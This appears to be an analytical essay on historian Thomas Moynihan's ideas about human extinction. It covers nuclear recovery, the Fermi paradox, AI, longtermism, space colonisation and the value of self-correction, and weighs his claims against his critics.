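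The argument also depends on the survivors recovering. Let N be the present population, F the number of future people at stake, and p the chance that the survivors rebuild. The expected loss of life is then 0.99N + (1 − p)F for the step from peace to 99%, and 0.01N + pF for the step from 99% to 100%. Because F is so much larger than N, the second step is worse only if p is above about one half. If p is 90%, it is about nine times worse. Wiblin said he was 90% confident that people would eventually regain today's technology after a nuclear war. However, he was imagining hundreds of millions of survivors, whereas 1% of the population in 1984 was under 50 million.

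Moynihan thinks recovery is fairly likely but distrusts confident estimates. He recalled the economist Robin Hanson saying that humanity would need about 20,000 years to get back to where it is now. Moynihan argued that we know our route to modern science was possible, but not that it was probable. China was ahead of Europe in technology for a long time but didn't have a scientific revolution. He is even more doubtful that another species would evolve human-like intelligence if we were gone, since that might take longer than the life of a star. This makes extinction look worse by comparison, but doubts about recovery make the 99% case look worse too, and he doesn't say how the two balance.

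### From nanotechnology to a field of research

Astronomers also became less hopeful in the 1980s about finding intelligent life elsewhere. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi had asked some colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the atomic bomb, why there was no sign of aliens. The galaxy is old, so if intelligent life tends to spread and transform its surroundings, we should see signs of it. Moynihan says this became a serious scientific puzzle once the early searchers' optimism had faded. Either we are among the first, or something stops civilisations before they spread, and people who lived with nuclear weapons could easily imagine that nuclear war was the cause.

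In the 1990s the subject was taken up by transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans and were then finding one another on the internet. Many had read the engineer K. Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. Such machines might create almost unlimited wealth, but they might also destroy the biosphere. Moynihan thinks this combination mattered because the better the future looked, the more there was to lose by dying out before reaching it. He traces the same concerns through later communities, including the rationalist forum LessWrong and effective altruism.

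He credits Nick Bostrom with turning these concerns into a field "almost single-handedly" by applying analytic philosophy, economics and evolutionary theory to questions that most academics had left to science fiction. That is generous, since he also says that the philosopher John Leslie had already written about them seriously. He told the FUTURES Podcast that Parfit had supervised Bostrom's doctorate, but this seems to be a mistake, because Bostrom earned it at the London School of Economics and Parfit taught at Oxford.

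Moynihan thinks a dedicated field helps researchers correct each other's guesses about the end of the world. Earlier scientists made these guesses in passing, in papers about something else, so critics responded to the main argument and ignored the guess. Researchers now write papers about the guesses themselves, and other researchers criticize them. For this to work, some of the critics have to come from outside the communities that already find the subject important.

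### COVID and climate

In February 2021, Moynihan said that people who denied the danger of COVID were showing an old habit of thought. He paraphrased them as saying that "we've gone through this in the past, we can go through it again", and compared this with Aristotle's assumption that we can know only what has already happened. He added that people in earlier pandemics "weren't aware of them as they were happening", and so had less of a duty to act.

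People in 1918 knew that a pandemic was happening, and many American cities closed their schools and theatres. The difference in 2020 was that scientists could read the virus's genome within weeks and make a vaccine within a year, and that greater power might bring a greater duty. Appealing to the past is sometimes reasonable, since humanity's survival of every natural pandemic so far is good evidence that the next won't kill everyone. But that record is no evidence that the next won't kill millions, as COVID did, and it is weak evidence about the danger from a designed pathogen.

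Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that pandemics, misinformation and political instability may matter most because they make other catastrophes more likely, and that researchers should pay more attention to such combinations of risks. He doesn't call COVID an existential risk.

Luke Robert Mason, the host of FUTURES, raised the main worry about climate. If a computer model shows Miami under water in twenty years, investors may treat the flood as settled and pay for sea walls when they could have helped to prevent it. Rockets to Mars might also make it easier to neglect the Earth. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when something protects them from the consequences. Moynihan agreed that predictions can change what they predict, as they do in stock markets, and noted that people also use the moral hazard argument against research into geoengineering, the deliberate cooling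 of the planet. But he doubted that looking for a remedy stops people from acting responsibly.

He answered that living things have value in themselves. Someone who believes this has reason both to protect the Earth, even if we had another planet ready to live on, and to spread life to other planets in case of a disaster here.

This explains why people shouldn't neglect the Earth, but Mason had asked whether they would. There is some evidence on that. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave some of their 650 or so participants information about one form of geoengineering, then offered everyone the chance to pay to cut emissions. The informed participants paid for more cuts, so Moynihan's doubt may be right about individuals, though governments and oil companies have other incentives.

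### AI

Moynihan's remarks on AI are brief and scattered. In 2021 he told the FUTURES Podcast that AI was one reason people were starting to take extinction seriously. He said AI was developing fast, but "that might not continue", because there had been booms and busts before. The boom has continued. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months.

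He was more careful with 80,000 Hours a few months later, saying that the record of forecasts about technology is so bad that "it's good to err on the side of caution". His examples come from J. B. S. Haldane, whose thinking about the far future he greatly admires. Haldane called the release of atomic energy "wildly unlikely" in an essay that Moynihan dates first to 1927 and then to 1932, the year before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Haldane also supposed that nobody would reach the Moon for eight million years, but people reached it 42 years later. Haldane underestimated the pace of technology, while forecasts about AI have often overestimated it. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Wiblin drew the safer lesson that we should spread our expectations over a wide range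 of dates.

Mason asked whether humans should be content to get out of the way if AI could preserve intelligence better than we can. The question has some force because Bostrom's first definition of existential risk, which Hear This Idea quotes, mentions the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI that outlived us might count as such life.

Moynihan warned against "narrow attachment to the human" as humans happen to be now. He said someone from the eleventh century probably wouldn't recognise us, and we should expect our descendants to be just as strange to us. Philosophers like Kant and Hegel claimed to speak for all humanity but in practice meant only some of it. People once cared enormously about bloodlines, and caring which planet someone comes from may one day seem just as irrational. He said that whether intelligence can exist without a body was a different question,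 and he left it open.

His examples don't quite match Mason's case. We are descended from the people of the eleventh century and replaced them gradually. A wider definition of humanity also includes more people, whereas replacement by AI would exclude everyone now alive. Since he has come to think that value depends on beings who can feel as well as on beings who can judge, it ought to matter to him whether an AI successor would feel anything.

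Moynihan also discussed AI on New Zealand radio in May 2025, in RNZ's *The evolution of a “Planetary Brain”*. The appearance was prompted by his magazine essay *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, which opens with a 1930 London play in which humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara that ends up doing all the world's thinking. According to RNZ's written account, he said that AI seems new and frightening because we imagine that thinking happens only inside heads. He argued that intelligence "has never been brain-bound", because we learn by copying parents and neighbours and our tools have always changed us, so AI extends a very old process.

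If things go well, he expects people to begin "cooperating with these systems", which will change us and what we want in a process with no final destination. He doesn't expect a utopia or an end to human problems. He also thinks that when single cells formed bodies, and solitary hunters formed large groups, each gave up some independence to a more powerful whole. Individual people would likewise lose some autonomy to a world brain, though he said one may not be possible.

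The comparison with cells is more alarming than he makes it sound, since a healthy body kills billions of its own cells every day. The comparison with older tools also leaves out what worries most people who study AI risk, which is that an AI system, unlike a dam, might pursue a goal of its own. Hear This Idea describes this danger, an AI far more capable than people and with values that conflict with theirs, but the description is the hosts'. Moynihan himself says very little about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

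### Golems and superintelligence

His most original comment on AI concerns an objection Wiblin often hears, which is that people have always told stories about creations that turn on their makers, and fears about AI are only the latest version. Wiblin mentioned *Frankenstein* and the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The apprentice story goes back to Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD. Wiblin's own reply was that an old story may reflect an old bias or old wisdom, and that only the evidence about AI can show which.

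Moynihan replied with a theory he credits to the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. An idea is minimally counterintuitive if it breaks one common-sense expectation, as a talking tree does. Such an idea spreads better than an ordinary one because it is striking, and better than a very strange one because it is easy to grasp. Boyer used this theory to explain religious beliefs, and in experiments in France, Gabon and Nepal, he and Charles Ramble found that people remembered such ideas better than ordinary ones.

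The golem, a clay figure that comes to life and rises against its maker, fits this well. Superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far beyond any human's, is in Moynihan's terms maximally counterintuitive, because it breaks many expectations at once. People reached the idea only after long work. He doesn't list the steps, but some appear elsewhere in his history. In the 1790s the French philosopher Condorcet suggested that gains in knowledge make further gains easier. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good applied a similar thought to machines. He argued that if designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than us could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

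This is a good answer to the claim that nothing has changed since the golem, but a weaker reason to believe in the danger, because an idea can be difficult and recent but still false. Moynihan says that maximally counterintuitive ideas spread "because they work", and that is true of atoms, which explained a great many experiments. But astronomers also spent centuries on elaborate systems of circles within circles to explain how the planets move around the Earth, and they were wrong.

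The old stories may be closer to the modern worry than Moynihan allows. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the broom does exactly what the apprentice told it to do, which isn't what he wanted, and he can't switch it off. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the story in 1960 to explain why learning machines might be dangerous, and he later titled a book *God & Golem, Inc.* But the story gives no reason to think that someone could build such a broom.

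### Living in the most important time

Moynihan thinks people are biased towards seeing their own time as the most important. Many medieval Christians, for example, expected Christ to return within a decade or so. But Moynihan thinks there are now better grounds for believing this about our own time. If history continues for a very long time, ours may be one of the periods that shaped its course, and if it ends soon, ours was the most important because it was nearly the last. A monk in the year 1000 could have made the same argument, but he had no evidence of a danger that people could cause or prevent. The case for our own time therefore depends on the evidence about particular technologies.

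Moynihan told RNZ that some paths lead to "wholesale destruction" within decades or even years, and that the world "seems more precarious than ever". He wouldn't put odds on extinction, but mentioned that the astronomer Martin Rees gives us a 50:50 chance of getting through this century and that Toby Ord puts the risk at one in six. Rees was writing about the survival of our present civilisation, and Ord's figure covers any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, so neither figure is for extinction alone. Hear This Idea prints a table of Ord's estimates for individual risks, including 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, but the hosts added it, not Moynihan.

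He has also suggested that we may be the first generation able to shape the far future knowingly. He told Wiblin that the disciples of Jesus had an enormous influence on history, but were trying to hasten its end. He thinks people only now understand enough about time, chance and value to choose their influence deliberately. He called this "quite a strong claim" and said he needed more evidence for it. The claim does need more evidence, particularly because his main example of failed forecasting is Haldane, who thought about the far future as carefully as anyone of his time and was still wrong by nearly eight million years.

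## What he wants general audiences to take from the history

Moynihan wants audiences to see that ideas can improve, and that humanity is worth preserving because it can find its own mistakes. He draws this lesson from a long record of clever people being badly wrong, which could also make people cynical about current beliefs.

### From suspicion to progress

He didn't start out believing this. As an English student he learned to read like Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, French philosophers who distrusted grand claims about reason and progress. His teachers expected students to critique the major Enlightenment texts, so he had to read them, and he found Kant more coherent than Foucault. He later told the podcast Hear This Idea that the approach he had been taught was a "very immodest totalisation of modesty", presumably because it goes from the sensible idea that anyone may be wrong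 to the claim that nobody gets closer to the truth.

He turned against this "suspicious" way of doing history and now looks for gains in understanding. In the *Essay on Man*, for instance, Alexander Pope says it is good that we don't know when the Earth will end, and compares us to a lamb licking the hand of its slaughterer. Moynihan calls this barbaric and thinks hardly anyone would say it now. He thinks people like Pope were as intelligent as we are but lacked the ideas to support their thinking, like someone with all the usual muscles and no skeleton.

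Wiblin raised the obvious problem that people in the past also thought they knew better than their ancestors. His own answer, which Moynihan agreed with, was that we could show a visitor from the past bacteria under a microscope and probably persuade them. This is a good test for science, but we could not use an instrument to show Pope that he was wrong about the lamb. Moynihan's best cases of moral progress are those where a moral view depended on a factual one. For example, someone who stops assuming that other planets are full of people loses a reason to be indifferent to the destruction of ours.

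Better knowledge can also make people behave worse. In New Books Network's interview about *Vanished* (2025), the historian Sadiah Qureshi says that once Europeans and Americans accepted extinction as a natural process, the discovery central to Moynihan's history, they used it to justify persecution and genocide. They predicted that peoples such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland were doomed to die out. Moynihan had already granted to Anti-Apocalyptus that the Enlightenment's failure to include everyone had criminal results, but he said this was no argument against its ideals. He is right, but that doesn't show that the discovery of extinction made anyone kinder.

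Moynihan recommends a modest belief in progress. He borrows William James's distinction between thinking that progress is inevitable and thinking only that it is possible. James called the second view meliorism. Some readers find it megalomaniacal of Moynihan to call earlier people immature. He replies that humanity has only just reached the age of eleven or twelve.

### Keeping history going

Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that "value is just the ability to correct ourselves", in response to people who think humanity's crimes count against its survival. He said those crimes would always be unforgivable, but that people who survive can right wrongs and might build a world good enough to make the whole of history look less cruel.

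This doesn't work as a definition, because a torturer can correct his technique. A change is an improvement only by some standard, and Moynihan had suggested in his book that humans create their own standards. If so, it is hard to see how humans could be mistaken about those standards. By the time he spoke to Wiblin, he had read more Sidgwick and decided that people discover what is valuable. On that view, self-correction matters because it helps us find out what is good and bring about more of it.

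His best argument for survival uses self-correction in this way. It depends on option value, the value of keeping possibilities open while we do not yet know which are best. It goes roughly like this:

1. We may be badly wrong about what matters, as people were when they thought nothing valuable could be lost for good.
2. Only further inquiry can show us where we are wrong.
3. Extinction would end that inquiry permanently.
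4. So "keeping history going" should come before other causes.

Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that other causes deal with problems people already recognise, which he called "utterly legitimate", whereas survival lets people discover causes that nobody has yet imagined.

The first three steps are strong, and even a pessimist can accept them. If later generations conclude that humanity does more harm than good, they can stop having children, but nobody can undo extinction. However, this assumes that they will be free to act on that conclusion, which they wouldn't be under a permanent tyranny. The argument therefore gives as much reason to protect free inquiry as to protect the species.

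The fourth step doesn't follow. Everything we value depends on oxygen in the air, but hardly anyone works to protect it, because it isn't running out. Whether survival should come first depends on how great the danger is and how much people can reduce it, compared with what they could achieve elsewhere.

The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out a further difficulty, which Rendall (2024) summarises in *Space settlement and the time of perils* before criticising Thorstad. The more likely we are to go extinct, the less likely we are to have a long future to save. If humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, it can expect to survive (1 − r)/r centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise this to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century, whatever r is. With a risk of one in six, for example, it would rise from five centuries to six.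 A century of human life is worth a great deal, but it doesn't automatically outweigh every other cause. The gain becomes enormous only if the danger is temporary and humanity is much safer after the present period. Rendall suspects that this would take "a real game-changer".

Critics of longtermism object more to its effect on people alive now. In its introduction to an interview with Torres, FoC Media (2023) describes longtermists as believing that all our ethical actions should focus on possible future lives. Torres argues in Tech Won't Save Us' *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite* that longtermism gives billionaires a way to justify ignoring present crises while they accumulate wealth. Moynihan avoids part of this criticism with his option-value argument, in which he doesn't count future lives at all and treats present causes as legitimate. But if survival comes first, it will take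 some money that could have helped people today, and he would still have to defend that choice.

### A silent sky

Moynihan also tells audiences to act as if nobody else will carry on if we fail. His reasoning starts with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such an old galaxy. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Even with long stops on the way, a civilisation that began a billion years before ours would have had time to reach every part of the galaxy.

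Moynihan traces the Fermi paradox to two ideas that developed in the 1800s. Industrialization led people to think that intelligence disturbs its surroundings on an ever larger scale, while scientists were learning not to assume that the universe was full of intelligent life. He says the silence from space made people reflect on themselves and think "there's something quite wrong here".

The silence may have a less ominous explanation. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Moynihan's in Oxford, showed with K. Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that a galaxy could easily have no civilisations. In one of their examples, nine things have to go right for a star to produce a civilisation, and the chance of each is between 0 and 20%. If we use the average of 10% for all nine, we should expect one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. But some of the nine chances may be close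 to zero. If we allow for that, there is more than a one in five chance that the galaxy contains no civilisations, even if civilisations never destroy themselves.

Moynihan thinks the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is the scientist most open to a charge of cosmic nonchalance, or not minding the loss of Earth because others exist elsewhere. Conway Morris studies convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. Eyes and echolocation each evolved several times, and dolphins, fish and the extinct ichthyosaurs all ended up with much the same shape. He thinks being human-like is so useful that evolution was bound to produce it. But Moynihan adds that Conway Morris calls it rash to assume, without evidence, that there are humans elsewhere. The subtitle of Conway Morris's book *Life's Solution* (2003) is *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

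The examples don't show that humans were inevitable, since eyes evolved dozens of times on Earth but a species that does science evolved only once. Hear This Idea quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote that "Homo sapiens is an entity, not a tendency". He thought that a virus or a change of climate in prehistoric Africa could easily have prevented humans from evolving.

Moynihan concludes that we should act as if we were the only intelligent beings in the universe. He doesn't need to go that far, because even if we were 90% sure that others would carry on without us, a 10% chance that everything depends on us would still be a good reason to take great care.

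When people accuse Moynihan of putting humans at the centre again, he answers, "That's not human centrism, it's just value centrism." He says humans are important because we can recognise value and act on it, not because we are unique, since every species is unique. He compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts up a computer. His argument answers the charge of favouritism well, because any other species with the same abilities would matter in the same way.

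### Spreading life beyond Earth

People could hardly plan to settle space while they thought it was already inhabited. In a feature reprinted by Jago News 24, Moynihan says that until about 1900 scholars "felt the Universe was full of value and humanoids". The earliest mention he has found of moving to other planets is a joke by Henry David Thoreau. In the 1830s John Adolphus Etzler, a German immigrant to America, had proposed running the world on wind, waves and sunlight. Thoreau, who preferred nature as it was, made fun of him by asking whether such improvers would eventually leave the ageing Earth for a better planet.

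Moynihan argued in earnest on the FUTURES Podcast that stars are pouring out energy onto dead rock, that the galaxy is full of "wasted real estate", and that we are almost obliged to do something about it, just as anyone who saw an art gallery burning would want to stop the fire. The comparison supports protecting life on Earth, which could be lost as the paintings could, but it doesn't support a duty to spread life to planets that have none.

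People outside his circles often ask him why anyone should want more value in the universe instead of being happy with what is already here. He told Wiblin he hoped to study where that intuition comes from, but he didn't say why it is wrong. His views also give him a reason for caution about spreading life. He thinks nature creates value only "haphazardly and blindly", and most wild animals die soon after birth, so new ecosystems could contain a great deal of suffering.

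Other critics compare space settlement with colonialism. According to Current Affairs' *Manifest Destiny in Space* (2023), Europe took other people's lands when its industry needed more materials, and companies that want to keep growing are now looking beyond Earth because all its land is taken. In Tech Won't Save Us' *The Dangerous Religion of the Corporate Space Race*, Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion and science, links the private space race to Manifest Destiny, the belief that Americans were meant to spread across their continent. Alina Utrata writes in Boston Review's *Lost in Space* (2021) that capitalism, colonialism and corporations "have always been violently intertwined" in the history of space exploration.

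The comparison with colonialism doesn't depend on Mars having inhabitants. An economy that can always take more from somewhere else never has to share what it has or live within limits. The companies that pay for the ships may also end up ruling the settlers, much as the East India Company came to rule much of India, and settlers who depend on their employer for air would find it hard to strike. Colonists also spoke of inhabited land as if it were empty. John Locke wrote that land left wholly to nature "is called, as indeed it is, waste", and others used his argument to justify taking land from Native Americans. Moynihan's phrase "wasted real estate" is uncomfortably close to this.

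Moynihan came closest to answering his critics when Mason asked whether to trust billionaires with the future. He said that some subjects are so important that it hardly matters who popularises them, and that wider discussion would bring in different voices. Later in 2021 he mocked the "space barons" in the *Guardian* for neglecting problems on Earth, although Harper thinks he shares their optimism about technology. Moynihan's aim is more life rather than more profit, and it matters morally that Mars is empty, since the worst wrongs of colonialism were done to people already living in the colonised lands. But he didn't tell Mason who would own or govern the settlements, which is the critics' main concern.

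Harper also objects to the "we" in such plans. He writes that Moynihan, Bostrom and Elon Musk all believe that "we — or, rather, they" have a duty to save humanity. *We the Living*, a defence of space settlement, dismisses complaints like this as rhetoric, arguing that "we" simply refers to the human species. That is a fair reply about who would die in a catastrophe, but Harper is asking who gets to decide what to do about it.

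### Hope, danger and the human virus

According to Moynihan, the first people to worry about extinction immediately began imagining ways to prevent it. One of his favourite examples is Lord Byron, who wondered whether people might someday use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Moynihan said in 2021 that this was nonsense in Byron's day, but that NASA now has a planetary defence programme. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

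Byron is an awkward example, though. In the full sentence, which Hear This Idea quotes, he says that a comet may destroy the globe "as it often has been and will be destroyed". He was imagining a world that ends again and again, so by Moynihan's own standard that half of the remark is a false friend, and only the plan to fight back sounds modern.

The power to move comets would bring its own dangers, because anyone who could steer a comet into Mars could presumably steer one into the Earth. In *Facing Space Based Reality*, Silber quotes the science writer Adam Becker, who asks how a country would feel if its greatest rival had drones that could steer comets into Mars.

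Moynihan calls this mixture of promise and danger the "high stakes worldview", a phrase he saw on Twitter and used in the working title of his next book. He thinks it describes modernity as well as anything does. People learned how much they could lose as they learned how much the future might hold. He told Wiblin that Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth would stay habitable for about 6 million more years, but that estimates rose to a trillion after the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. (Today's estimates are nearer one billion.) He thinks researchers have so far written more about disasters than about "existential hope", the chance that the future will be far better than we expect. Sandberg is writing a book about good futures, *Grand Futures*, and Moynihan hopes it will give people "a greater sense of the menu".

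Harper calls *X-Risk* "wildly Panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who insists that everything is for the best. Moynihan had rejected that label months earlier on the FUTURES Podcast, saying that a good future won't arrive by itself and "we have to forge it ourselves". That is a fair answer to the label, but Harper also quotes the book's claim that the way to the future "is the path of bioenhancement", and Moynihan told Mason that the human is "boundlessly revisable". Given the history of eugenics, it is reasonable to ask who would make these changes to humans.

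Readers often comment under Moynihan's articles that human extinction would be a good thing. Others agree with Thanos, the film villain who kills half of all living things to save the rest from overpopulation. Moynihan traces the idea that humans are a virus to the followers of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. In the 1950s and 1960s, some neo-Malthusians recommended sterilisation programmes for poor countries. Moynihan says that environmentalists no longer propose such programmes and didn't invent the idea, but that some of the feeling survives. He also suspects vanity, because people who can't believe that the universe exists for humanity may still like to think of humanity as its greatest villain.

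The history he points to is real, and its consequences were terrible. In 1976 and 1977, India's government sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under threat or by force. But Moynihan is using the suspicious method himself, discrediting a present belief by its ugly origins. Harper does the same to him by tracing the study of existential risk back to eugenics. Such origins are a warning about where a belief can lead, but they don't make it false.

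Some people also favour extinction for reasons that have nothing to do with Malthus. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms a person. He says the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Calling this argument vanity doesn't answer it. Option value is a better reply, because if humanity survives, people can still choose to die out if they later decide that Benatar is right, although more people will have suffered by then.

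### History as useful work

Moynihan told Wiblin that anyone who wants to shape the far future should know how ideas about it have changed. He said that studying history can reveal what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, a fact that changes your whole plan, like finding out in the woods that your compass is broken. His example is geology, where some of the scientists who overturned uniformitarianism, the dogma of slow, steady change, also studied its history. They found that Charles Lyell, who trained as a lawyer, had won the argument partly through persuasion and prestige. In 1965, fifteen years before the Alvarezes reported their iridium findings, Gould published a paper questioning whether uniformitarianism was necessary. The history probably made geologists more willing to listen, but the iridium evidence was what convinced them.

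Even so, he doesn't recommend the career to most people. After his doctorate he applied for more than 30 jobs and got about five replies, all rejections. He was close to giving up on academia when he got the grant for his existential risk research. He thinks economic history and the history of technology have produced useful results more reliably than the history of ideas, and that an economist has better options if academia doesn't work out.

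He has several questions for those who try it anyway: why people begin to care about outsiders, how a society's values become locked in, and which inventions would come back after a collapse. For the last question, he likes a method from the researcher Karim Jebari. If several societies invented something independently, people would probably invent it again. Farming easily meets this standard because it began separately in several parts of the world. Modern science may have begun only once, so the method can't be used to tell whether it would return.
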